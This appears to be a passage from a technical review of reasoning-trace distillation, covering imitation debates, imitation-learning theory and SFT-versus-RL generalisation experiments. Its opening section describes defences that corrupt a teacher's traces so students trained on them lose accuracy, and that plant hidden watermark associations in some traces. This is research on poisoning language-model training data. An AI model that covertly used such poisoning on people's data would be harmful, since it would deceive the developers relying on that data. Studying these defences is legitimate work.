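The best student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.9% to 13.6%, while the teacher's answers became slightly more accurate. Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger students lose more accuracy, perhaps because they learn the corrupted reasoning better. On GSM8K, the stronger students' larger drops mostly reflect their higher starting accuracy, since all three students lost between 80% and 85% of their original accuracy. On MATH, stronger students also lost a larger share of their accuracy, with losses of about 35%, 47% and 69% from the weakest student to the strongest.

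The teacher's 22.3-point gain on MATH may not carry over to frontier models. Its score rose because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher and corrected its mistakes. A frontier company protecting its best model would have no stronger rewriter, and these experiments did not test whether a weaker one could alter the trace without introducing errors.

The result still matters for anyone who collects traces, because the usual pipeline keeps any trace whose final answer is correct, and rewritten traces pass that check. A developer could train a student on a large set of fluent traces with correct answers and get a model that can barely solve school arithmetic problems. The developer would discover this when testing the student, after paying for the data.

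Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a hidden association that the teacher's owner can look for in a suspected student. They watermarked 10% of the traces. Using 20 test questions, they detected the watermark in 99% to 100% of trials, depending on the student, and raised false alarms in at most 2%. Companies that forbid training on their outputs could use such watermarks to support an accusation. This would be better evidence than traffic records alone because it comes from the student itself.

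It is less clear how well these defences would work against a determined developer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that researchers usually test them on a student that trains equally on every trace it receives, whereas a real distiller might filter the data or give some examples more weight. Ma and colleagues did try paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their important steps, but both generally made the students perform even worse. However, their main experiments all used SFT alone, and the students in the tests of lost accuracy had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

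That leaves out the RL that often follows distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained further with RL. OpenAI's two students still differed after RL, but OpenAI used only a little, so its experiment doesn't show whether more RL would have closed the gap.

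## Early experiments on copying stronger language models

Companies that hide or alter their models' reasoning traces assume that a student model would gain real ability from training on them. In 2023, an influential group of researchers argued that students trained to copy a stronger model's output gained little except its style. The objection about generalisation grew out of that argument and related experiments, all of which predate reasoning models.

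### Teaching small models to write out their steps

By 2022, researchers knew that large language models solved harder problems when prompted to work step by step, but models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters seemed to gain almost nothing from this. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) instead trained small models on a large model's solutions. They had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solve the training questions for 12 tasks, then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the solutions with correct final answers.

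On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student scored 5% when only prompted to reason step by step, 33% after training on one teacher-written solution per question, and 53% after training on up to 64. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) also describes about 30 solutions per question as key to teaching a 1.3-billion-parameter model. On puzzles about dates and shuffled objects, Ho and colleagues' student outscored its teacher. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, training on the correct answers alone gave 76%, compared with 57% for training on solutions.

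Ho and colleagues tested their students on the tasks they had trained on, so the scores don't show how much the training weakened their other abilities. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. Their students were FlanT5 models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The teacher, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K questions, and 130,000 of them had the right answer. They also trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for its five most likely tokens at each step, which OpenAI's API still provided.

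They treated three sets of primary-school word problems (MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP) as out-of-domain and used BIG-Bench Hard to measure general ability. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Test | 250 million parameters | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.0 → 13.4 | 13.5 → 22.4 | 16.1 → 27.1 |
| MultiArith | 7.0 → 29.7 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 51.7 → 63.0 |
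| ASDiv | 4.2 → 20.9 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 36.5 → 37.6 |
| SVAMP | 3.8 → 14.2 | 17.7 → 23.8 | 39.7 → 35.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 24.2 → 3.1 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 47.4 → 19.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, step by step | 25.9 → 0.1 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The students mostly coped with new wording but failed badly at retention. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which forces it to give up general ability to gain a special one. That can't fully explain the result, because the step-by-step scores fell to zero within the first 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, before the students had made most of their gains in mathematics. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are also multiple-choice, so even guessing would score well above zero. A score of 0% suggests that the students had stopped giving answers in a usable form, which is a different failure from reasoning badly.

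Fu and colleagues took all of their training data from one set of arithmetic problems. Later developers usually mix in other material, as DeepSeek did for its R1 students, so the size of the losses Fu and colleagues found is a poor guide to current practice. They also found a smaller trade-off, in which the checkpoint with the best GSM8K score was not the best on the other word problems. A developer who wants generalisation should therefore choose checkpoints using problems from outside the training set.

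### The false promise of imitation

In the spring of 2023, several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's newly released base model, on the output of OpenAI's models. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 responses, and Vicuna on conversations that people had shared online. Vicuna's developers reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

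Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that conclusion by training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, drawn from shared ChatGPT conversations, a published collection of ChatGPT's answers, and posts by ChatGPT bots on Discord. The data consisted of ordinary chat responses on many subjects, not long reasoning traces, and no verifier had checked them.

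About 70 crowd workers compared the students' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends. More imitation data barely changed the ratings, but a larger base model improved them.

On automatic tests, however, students trained on the broad mixture did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The tests were MMLU, HumanEval (programming) and Natural Questions (factual questions on topics found in Wikipedia). Adding data didn't improve the students' scores, but their style came steadily closer to ChatGPT's, as the next table shows for the 13-billion-parameter model. The last column compares two ChatGPT responses with each other, which gives a rough ceiling on similarity.

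| Similarity to ChatGPT's response | Base model | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT and the student model both explain how one RL algorithm improves on another. The student's response has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have trouble noticing the errors. The researchers had also removed programming questions from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

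Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better than imitating it on a broad mixture. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained students on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model scored 20 on Natural Questions. Training on the targeted set raised the score to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31, while training on the broad mixture lowered it to 15.

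The 6,000 questions probably did not teach the student many of the facts in the test. The scoring accepts only an exact match, so the student probably gained by learning to answer in a few words, while the broadly trained student probably lost points by learning to answer conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected a conflict between conversational training and the tests. If so, part of the apparent loss of knowledge was a change in how the student worded its answers.

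In the peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), the researchers added GSM8K, where broad imitation again failed to help, and a news summarisation task, where it helped somewhat. On the summarisation task, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on a standard measure of word overlap rose from 27.3 to 30.7 with broad data and to 33.6 with targeted data, compared with 39.9 for ChatGPT. The researchers called imitation a false promise outright in the 2023 abstract, but in the 2024 abstract they acknowledged that it is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

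### Two replies in June 2023

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained LLaMA models on twelve instruction datasets and found that performance depended heavily on the choice of data. Training on shared chatbot conversations raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 14.5% to 27.0% on GSM8K and from 42.3% to 49.3% on MMLU. Its GSM8K score fell to 9.5% with Alpaca's data and rose to 40.0% with step-by-step solutions written by people, a larger gain than any single model-written dataset produced.

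These gains contradict Gudibande and colleagues' finding that broad imitation helped on none of their benchmarks. The two groups used different data mixtures and training settings, which may explain the disagreement. They agreed that the base model matters most, that no student matched ChatGPT overall, and that ratings are misleading. Across Wang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a response.

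Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft, answered the critique more directly in *Orca*. They argued that earlier students had trained on too few responses, which also showed too little of the teacher's reasoning. They took questions from a large public collection of language tasks and added instructions, such as to think step by step and justify the answer. ChatGPT answered about five million of these and GPT-4 about one million. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the explanations scored 49.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna and 48.9% for ChatGPT. On AGIEval, a collection of exams such as the SAT and LSAT, it scored 41.7%, compared with 29.3% for Vicuna and 47.2% for ChatGPT.

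Orca showed that imitation could raise scores on reasoning tests as well as ratings, but it did not show that the explanations caused the gains. Its training set was far larger than Vicuna's and covered different questions, many of them from academic tasks similar to the tests. Settling this would require training on the same questions with and without explanations, as Boizard and colleagues later did with traces. The tie with ChatGPT also makes Orca look better than it should, because ChatGPT answered without step-by-step prompting. In Fu and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompting with worked examples raised code-davinci-002's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 56.6% to 73.9%.

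### The critique, premise by premise

The argument against imitation has two premises: models learn form from imitation data with little training, and their ability comes mainly from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can't close a large gap in ability, at least without an enormous and far more varied dataset. Their largest imitation dataset was thousands of times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining data.

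Later studies have supported the premise about form. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and in 43% of cases people judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that 100 examples removed most formatting errors. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that minimal examples of the format taught a 1-billion-parameter model the form of a solution, after which RL improved the reasoning itself.

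Zhou and colleagues gave the premise about pretraining its best-known statement, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use. For facts, the evidence mostly supports this. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and learning them made it worse at recalling others. They summarised the effect on test accuracy, in percent, as

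accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that goes on to learn everything about 36.4%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes the same problem: fine-tuning adds new facts slowly and quickly damages old ones.

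The premise holds less well for reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The first scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the second 46.5%, although GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the first model's responses 84% of the time. As the training set grew, reasoning errors kept falling long after formatting errors had levelled off. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that superficial changes were enough to make a model safe and polite but left a gap in mathematics.

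A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the ability was there all along and was merely hard to bring out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made that reply testable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with parameters θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

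P is a program that adapts the model, including any training data or extra parameters it contains, and δ is the target score. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so each program found gives only an upper bound. With a pretrained model, strong scores were reachable but could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training (the instruction and reasoning training that follows pretraining), far shorter programs reached the same scores, some of them only kilobytes long. Pretraining can therefore make an ability reachable but still leave it needing a long program, and the length of that program matters to a developer as much as whether the ability is reachable.

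Training on long verified traces has a larger effect, because some students then solve problems that their base models practically never solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's accuracy on one attempt from its capability, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its capability on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. A problem that a model fails 256 times is therefore probably beyond it.

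Kim and colleagues compared one of DeepSeek's distilled models with a student they trained only on teacher solutions to problems its base model could already sometimes solve. Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's gained much capability. They conclude that distillation increases a model's capability only when it introduces new knowledge. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gain for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student but attributes it to new reasoning patterns. Kim and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because DeepSeek's training set also covered many subjects. Under either explanation, the student learned something from its teacher that it couldn't readily produce before.

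For reasoning, that undermines the premise about pretraining, and therefore the general conclusion that imitation can't close a large gap. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came close to DeepSeek-R1 in competition mathematics. It had a much better base model and far more data, the advantages that Gudibande and colleagues said imitators lacked, and was trained on nearly 30 times as many tokens as their largest set contained. The traces were also longer and mostly verified, so it's unclear from this result which of these changes mattered most.

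DeepSeek's results are also consistent with what Gudibande and colleagues found about broad and targeted imitation. Most of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and code, so its students' high mathematics scores are a case of targeted imitation, which their study had already found to work. Gudibande and colleagues warned about tasks that the training data barely covered, and a high score on AIME is no evidence about those.

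## What theory says about imitation beyond the training data

The 2023 experiments showed that student models gained little on tasks their training data barely covered, but did not establish why. Mathematical results on imitation offer several explanations. Most of these results concern robots, game-playing programs or very small networks, so whether they apply to language models depends on their assumptions.

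A distilled student can encounter unfamiliar text for two reasons, which people often confuse. One is exposure bias, which can arise even on a familiar question, because a student that makes a mistake then has to continue text the teacher would never have written. The other is a question shift, in which the question is of a new kind, as when a student trained on algebra is asked about contract law. The classic theorem on imitation concerns exposure bias, whereas the objection about generalisation concerns question shifts.

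### How slips compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that theorem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, while studying programs that learn video games from demonstrations. To apply it to traces, suppose that a trace has T tokens and that each token gets a penalty between 0 and 1, with higher penalties for worse tokens. Let ε be the student's slip rate, the average chance that its next token differs from the teacher's when it continues text that the teacher wrote.

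Until its first slip, the student's text is the same as the teacher's. The chance that it slips at all is at most Tε, the sum of the chances over all T tokens. After a slip the student is in text unlike anything it trained on, and in the worst case every remaining token costs 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two gives

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a trace. The table works this out for a slip rate of 1 in 1,000, assuming that slips are independent and that the teacher's own text costs nothing. The last column is for a student that never recovers, so every token from its first slip onwards costs 1.

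| Tokens in the trace | Chance of no slip | Bound on the extra cost | Largest possible cost | Cost if the student never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,001 |

At 1,000 tokens the bound equals the largest possible number of errors, and at 10,000 it is ten times the largest possible number, so it is uninformative for traces of realistic length. Compounding is still harmful, since the student in the last column gets 90% of a 10,000-token trace wrong.

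Costs can really grow with the square of the length, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / 4ε + 1/2

This formula applies to a task in which one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. With 1,000 tokens and a slip rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives 284 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not compound.

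Language models probably do better than these examples suggest. Departing from the teacher's wording is often not a mistake, since the teacher would word the solution differently on a second attempt. Reasoning models also go back over their work and sometimes correct it. Ross and colleagues show that recovery can lower the bound on the extra cost to uTε, where u is the most a slip would add to the total cost if the teacher took over straight afterwards. With u = 20, a 1,000-token trace and the same slip rate, the extra cost is at most 20.

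However, ε is now the slip rate on text the student wrote, and training on the teacher's traces doesn't control that rate. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the student act, ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reached, add those answers to the training set and train again. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

### Why longer traces need not be worse

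Ross and Bagnell's bound is pessimistic partly because it takes the slip rate per token as given. SFT minimises the loss on whole traces, and a developer usually cares only whether the final answer is right. Under some further conditions, these two facts give a bound that doesn't include the trace's length.

Suppose that the teacher always writes the same trace for a given question, and that training chooses among N possible students, one of which copies the teacher perfectly. The perfect copy has a loss of zero, so any student with the lowest loss must reproduce all n training traces with certainty. Now take a student that fails to do this on a share γ of all questions. The chance that none of those questions turns up among the n in the training set is (1 − γ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−γn). Adding up this chance over all N students shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen student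 has

γ ≤ ln(N/δ) / n

With a million possible students, 10,000 traces and δ = 1%, γ is at most 0.18%, so the student's accuracy is within 0.18 percentage points of the teacher's, whether the traces have 100 tokens or 10,000. Slips still compound, but a student that reproduces thousands of long traces must have a very low slip rate. For 10,000-token traces, a γ of 0.18% corresponds to about one slip in 5.5 million tokens.

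Several of the conditions may not hold for real students. A model with 1.5 billion parameters probably can't copy one with 671 billion perfectly, however long it trains. Teachers sample their traces at random, so the error can shrink as 1/√n rather than 1/n. The score must not grow with the length of the trace, which holds for a single final answer but not for a task in which every step counts. Language models do meet the condition that the student uses the same parameters at every position, without which N would grow with length.

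The number of possible students, N, is a bigger problem. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, ln N is about 78 billion. With DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 examples, the bound on γ comes to more than 96,000, but γ is a share and can't exceed 1. Taken literally, this bound is therefore as uninformative for a large network as Ross and Bagnell's is for a long trace. It does show that imitation doesn't inevitably fail on long traces. Whether a particular student drifts has to be measured, and Yan and colleagues did observe drift in theirs.

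### Questions of a new kind

In both arguments, the student's test questions come from the same source as its training questions, and the error rate is an average over that source, so neither argument covers a shift to other kinds of questions. A student could copy the teacher perfectly on every algebra problem, with ε and γ both zero, and still give arbitrary answers to questions about contract law.

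A guarantee for new questions depends on assuming that something carries over from the training data. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) assume that the individual steps carry over. In their example, a model has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, and must then translate from English to German. It has seen no examples of the whole task, but it can solve it by writing out the French first.

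For a task of T steps, with k tokens in each step, they prove that

final error ≤ (B k / log 2) × (sum of the T step errors)

The errors are average losses per token, and B is a cap on that loss. If B is 4.6 and a task has ten one-token steps, each with an error of 0.001, the final error is at most 0.07. With 50 tokens per step, the bound rises to 3.3, not far below the cap. The bound is therefore most informative when the steps are short.

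Liang and colleagues also consider the case where the steps are unfamiliar. For each step, they add a term to the bound equal to the largest gap any possible student could have between its error on the training steps and its error on the new ones. More training data of the same kind doesn't reduce that term. For a student that moves from algebra to law, the term could be large enough to make the bound useless.

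Their result makes the objection about generalisation more precise. A new problem made of familiar steps is a much milder shift than one that needs steps the student has never learned, although a test could count both as out-of-domain. Even for the milder shift, the result depends on two conditions that real models may not meet. First, the model must always choose its most likely token, whereas developers usually sample. Second, the text available at each step must contain everything needed for the next one.

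### Copying without a verifier

Trace distillation discards some information even on familiar questions. The developer's verifier removes wrong solutions, but the student then gives equal weight to every remaining solution, whether quick or roundabout. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) analyse how much this can reduce the student's performance.

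In their setting, the student may write up to H tokens. It scores nothing until it reaches the correct solution, then one point for each remaining token. If H is 10,000, a student that finds the solution at token 4,000 scores about 6,000, so the score depends on speed as well as accuracy.

The analysis compares two ways of using n samples. A cloning method gets n correct traces from an expert, without their scores. A verifier-based method gets n of the base model's attempts with their scores, but no expert traces. It trains verifiers to predict the scores, then picks the student with the highest worst-case score across the verifiers that fit the data.

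In the worst case, every cloning method falls short of the expert by an amount of order H/√n, while the verifier-based method falls short by at most order H/n. If n and H are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants and logarithms. When n grows in proportion to H, the gap between them grows as the square root of H.

Out of a possible 10,000 points, however, those shortfalls are only 1% and 0.01%. As a share of the maximum score, the cloning method's shortfall is of order 1/√n, so it shrinks as the data grow. The theorem shows that copying correct traces can use data less efficiently than learning from scores, but it doesn't show that copying fails.

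The advantage also depends on the base model. Its attempts must vary widely in score, which makes the expert's mixture of traces hard to copy. It must also have a reasonable chance of scoring well above its own average, because the verifier-based method relies on such attempts to improve. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the pretrained models they examined. In a toy task where the answer had to contain a hidden code for five input symbols, they also found that the gap between SFT and RL widened as they increased the data and the token budget together.

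The most questionable condition for trace distillation is that the expert must stay close to the base model. Setlur and colleagues measure this distance by the χ² divergence, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² over traces sampled from the base model, where q and p are the probabilities that the expert and the base model give to a trace. Suppose the expert is the base model with its wrong attempts removed. If the base model's success rate is s, the divergence is 1/s − 1. It is 1 for a success rate of 50%, 99 for 1% and about a million for one in a million.

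The theorem applies only when the divergence is modest. It requires the base model to have a fair chance of beating its average by a margin that grows with the divergence, and no attempt can score more than H, so a large enough divergence makes this impossible. A teacher like DeepSeek-R1 writes solutions that a small base model would almost never produce, so the theorem probably does not cover it. This may be why DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student could beat the same model trained with RL without contradicting the theorem. The test problems also come from the same distribution as the training problems, so the result does not directly apply to question shifts.

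### Learning which steps occur together

A stronger case against SFT on new questions comes from research on planning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents a plan as a path through a network of nodes joined by one-way links. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, each node is an arrangement of the blocks and each link is a legal move. The model receives a starting node and a target node and has to write out a path from one to the other.

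They assume that the model chooses each next node by looking only at the target and the node where it currently is. Under that assumption, the best possible solution for SFT is

P(next | target, current) = N(target, current, next) / N(target, current)

where N counts how often each combination occurs in the training paths. If the student has seen a certain target and current node together ten times, and the path went left in seven of them, it will go left 70% of the time. If it has never seen the two together, any output at all is consistent with a perfect training loss.

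Suppose the training data include a path from A through B to C, and another from C through D to E. Together they make a path from A to E. But the training data contain no examples of being at A with E as the target, so the training loss does not favour the right move there. The student has learned which nodes occur together, but not transitivity, the principle that paths can be joined.

RL does better because the model explores. While looking for a route from X to E, it may pass through A, which supplies the missing count. The loss function does not account for the advantage. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, a basic form of RL has the same loss as SFT on the correct paths that the model has just written itself. A developer could therefore get the same benefit by repeatedly sampling the student's own attempts and running SFT on the correct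 ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a random network of 100 nodes. They trained a one-layer transformer on ten random paths for each of about 20% of the connected pairs. On the remaining pairs, accuracy fell steadily when they continued SFT on the same data, and rose with RL. But without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RL gradually reduced the variety of paths the model wrote. Eventually the model produced only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall as well.

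A large language model can violate the central assumption because it has many layers and reads the entire trace, so it can use more than the target and its current position. Pretraining may also have already taught it that routes can be joined. Its output for combinations absent from the training data then depends on what it learned before and on how its parameters link similar cases. Reasoning traces also differ from random paths because they include dead ends and the teacher's reasons for leaving them. The theorem establishes that the training paths alone don't force a student to learn transitivity, but a pretrained student might still learn it.

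### How common a method has to be

If SFT reproduces frequencies, how often must a method occur in the training data before a student can use it elsewhere? Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, prompted by their experiments with Qwen models.

In their simplified model, every question has K correct answers, each standing for one method of solving it. Each method has one cue, a token that suggests it, and the rest of the question is filler words. A training question normally contains a mixture of cues, so many methods will work. In the SFT data, one method for each question is common and the others are rare.

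The out-of-domain test uses the same questions but leaves only one cue in each, so only one method works. The error is 1 minus the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let p be the share of a question's SFT examples that use the method required by the test. After SFT the error depends on p, while after RL it is tiny whichever method the test requires. The table shows both errors for K = 1,000, using natural logarithms.

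| Share of SFT examples using the method | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 1/log K, or 14.5% | Error of order 1/K³, or one in a billion | Error of order 1/K³ |
| Between 0.1% and 14.5% | No result | Error of order 1/K³ |
| p ≤ 1/K, or 0.1% | Error of at least 50% | Error of order 1/K³ |

SFT therefore matches RL on common methods but can fall far behind on rare ones. On the original questions, both kinds of training keep the probability of a wrong answer below (log K)/K, or 0.7% in this example. A student could answer almost every question in its training domain correctly and still fail at least half the time when a question requires a rare method. Critics of distillation describe this same pattern, and here the mixture of methods in the data causes it.

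The condition for success is hard to meet because the shares for one question add up to 1, so at most log K methods can each reach 1/log K. With 1,000 methods, at most six can. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they cover more of the rare methods. More samples do make a rare method more likely to appear at all. But the theorem's condition is about shares, and more samples from the same teacher under the same conditions don't change each method's expected share. The theorem more directly supports mixing teachers or deliberately giving rare methods more weight.

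Hou and colleagues' model is much simpler than a real student. It has one layer and takes a single training step, which changes only its attention, the weight it gives to each token of the question. A fixed output layer already links every cue to its answer, so the methods are built in and the model only has to learn to attend to the cues. A real student may have to learn the method itself. In addition, the theorem holds for large K and doesn't give exact constants, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

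The setting particularly favours RL. The model trains on the exact expected reward, which counts all K correct answers equally, so it can learn a rare method without first sampling it. Real RL learns only from methods that appear in its rollouts. Wang and colleagues found that continued RL can narrow a model's repertoire to one solution, whereas in Hou and colleagues' theorem the model learns every method equally well. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes a single step with perfect information, while Wang and colleagues' result comes from many steps with random samples, which is closer to actual training.

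The test is also a mild question shift, because every question and every cue is familiar and only the mixture of cues has changed. This is closer to a change in wording than to a move from mathematics to law.

### Steps that rest on knowledge the student lacks

Unlike the work discussed so far, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. An imitator watches many rounds without being given this information.

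The imitator learns a perfectly accurate model of the expert's behaviour. The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize inside. When the imitator has to choose, it picks a box at random, as the expert appeared to do in the data, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The correct probability is still one half, but the imitator treats its own guess as though an informed expert had made it.

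Let θ be the hidden information, a the action and o what happens afterwards. The imitator's estimate of θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor treats the action as evidence about θ. This is right for an expert's action, because the expert knew θ, but the factor should be left out for the imitator's own action.

The error can outweigh contrary evidence. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to 8%, but with the extra factor it rises to 33%. In the paper's three sample runs, two of the imitators that included the factor mostly kept playing a wrong machine, while all three that left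 it out settled on the best one.

A similar thing could happen with reasoning traces. A teacher that has learned a theorem states it and builds on it. A student that hasn't learned the theorem can still learn to state one confidently at that point in a solution, instead of learning to infer what it needs. At test time, it may make up a theorem and reason from it as if it were established. Filtering the traces by their final answers doesn't prevent this, since the teacher's assertions were correct.

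A larger student or more data can lower the slip rate in Ross and Bagnell's bound, but neither removes this bias. Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger. The student acts first, and the expert, who knows θ, then shows what it would have done. A student that guesses box 1 would see the expert choose box 2 half the time, and so learn that its own guess was no evidence about θ. Recorded traces can't provide this correction in general, because once the student departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what the teacher would have done next.

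Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the student can infer the hidden information from what it observes. A mathematics problem usually states everything needed to solve it, whereas a medical or legal question may depend on facts that the teacher remembers and the student doesn't. Training on traces full of recalled facts should therefore cause more trouble than training on traces that derive each step. Consistent with this, Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on unfamiliar facts damages its recall of other facts.

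A weak student may have the problem even in mathematics. A strong teacher can see that an expression factorises and write down the factors without explanation. The information is in the question, but a student that can't extract it is in the same position as the imitator in front of the boxes. Long traces may reduce the difficulty, because they often show the teacher trying a step, checking it and changing course. This gives the student examples of claims that turn out to be wrong, which the expert with the boxes never provides.

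## Experiments with tasks whose rules or length can be changed

To test how a student model handles new questions, a researcher has to know which questions are new to it. This is hard with ordinary mathematics problems because few developers publish their pretraining text, and two problems that look different may need the same method. Artificial tasks such as games avoid this difficulty because the researcher writes the rules and can change one between training and testing, keep the rest fixed, and check every answer with a program. The slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises comes from an experiment of this kind.

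### A card game and street navigation

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed-rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets. It learns to turn using compass directions, such as north, and in the test it has to use relative directions, such as left.

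Both tasks also have versions with images. For these, Chu and colleagues changed the appearance but kept the rules, training on cards from black suits and testing on red ones, or training on routes in New York and testing on routes in cities around the world.

They began with a short round of SFT. They then trained one copy of that checkpoint with more SFT on expert answers and another with RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The table gives the percentage scores under the changed conditions.

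| What changed | Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Rule | Navigation in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Rule | Navigation with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Appearance | Cards as images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Appearance | Navigation with images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

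RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the size of the effect varied a good deal. RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points on cards with changed values, while SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to navigate by relative directions. The navigation scores under the changed rule are for single steps, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The worldwide test has only 18 routes, so if the last row gives the share completed, SFT's decline there is one route.

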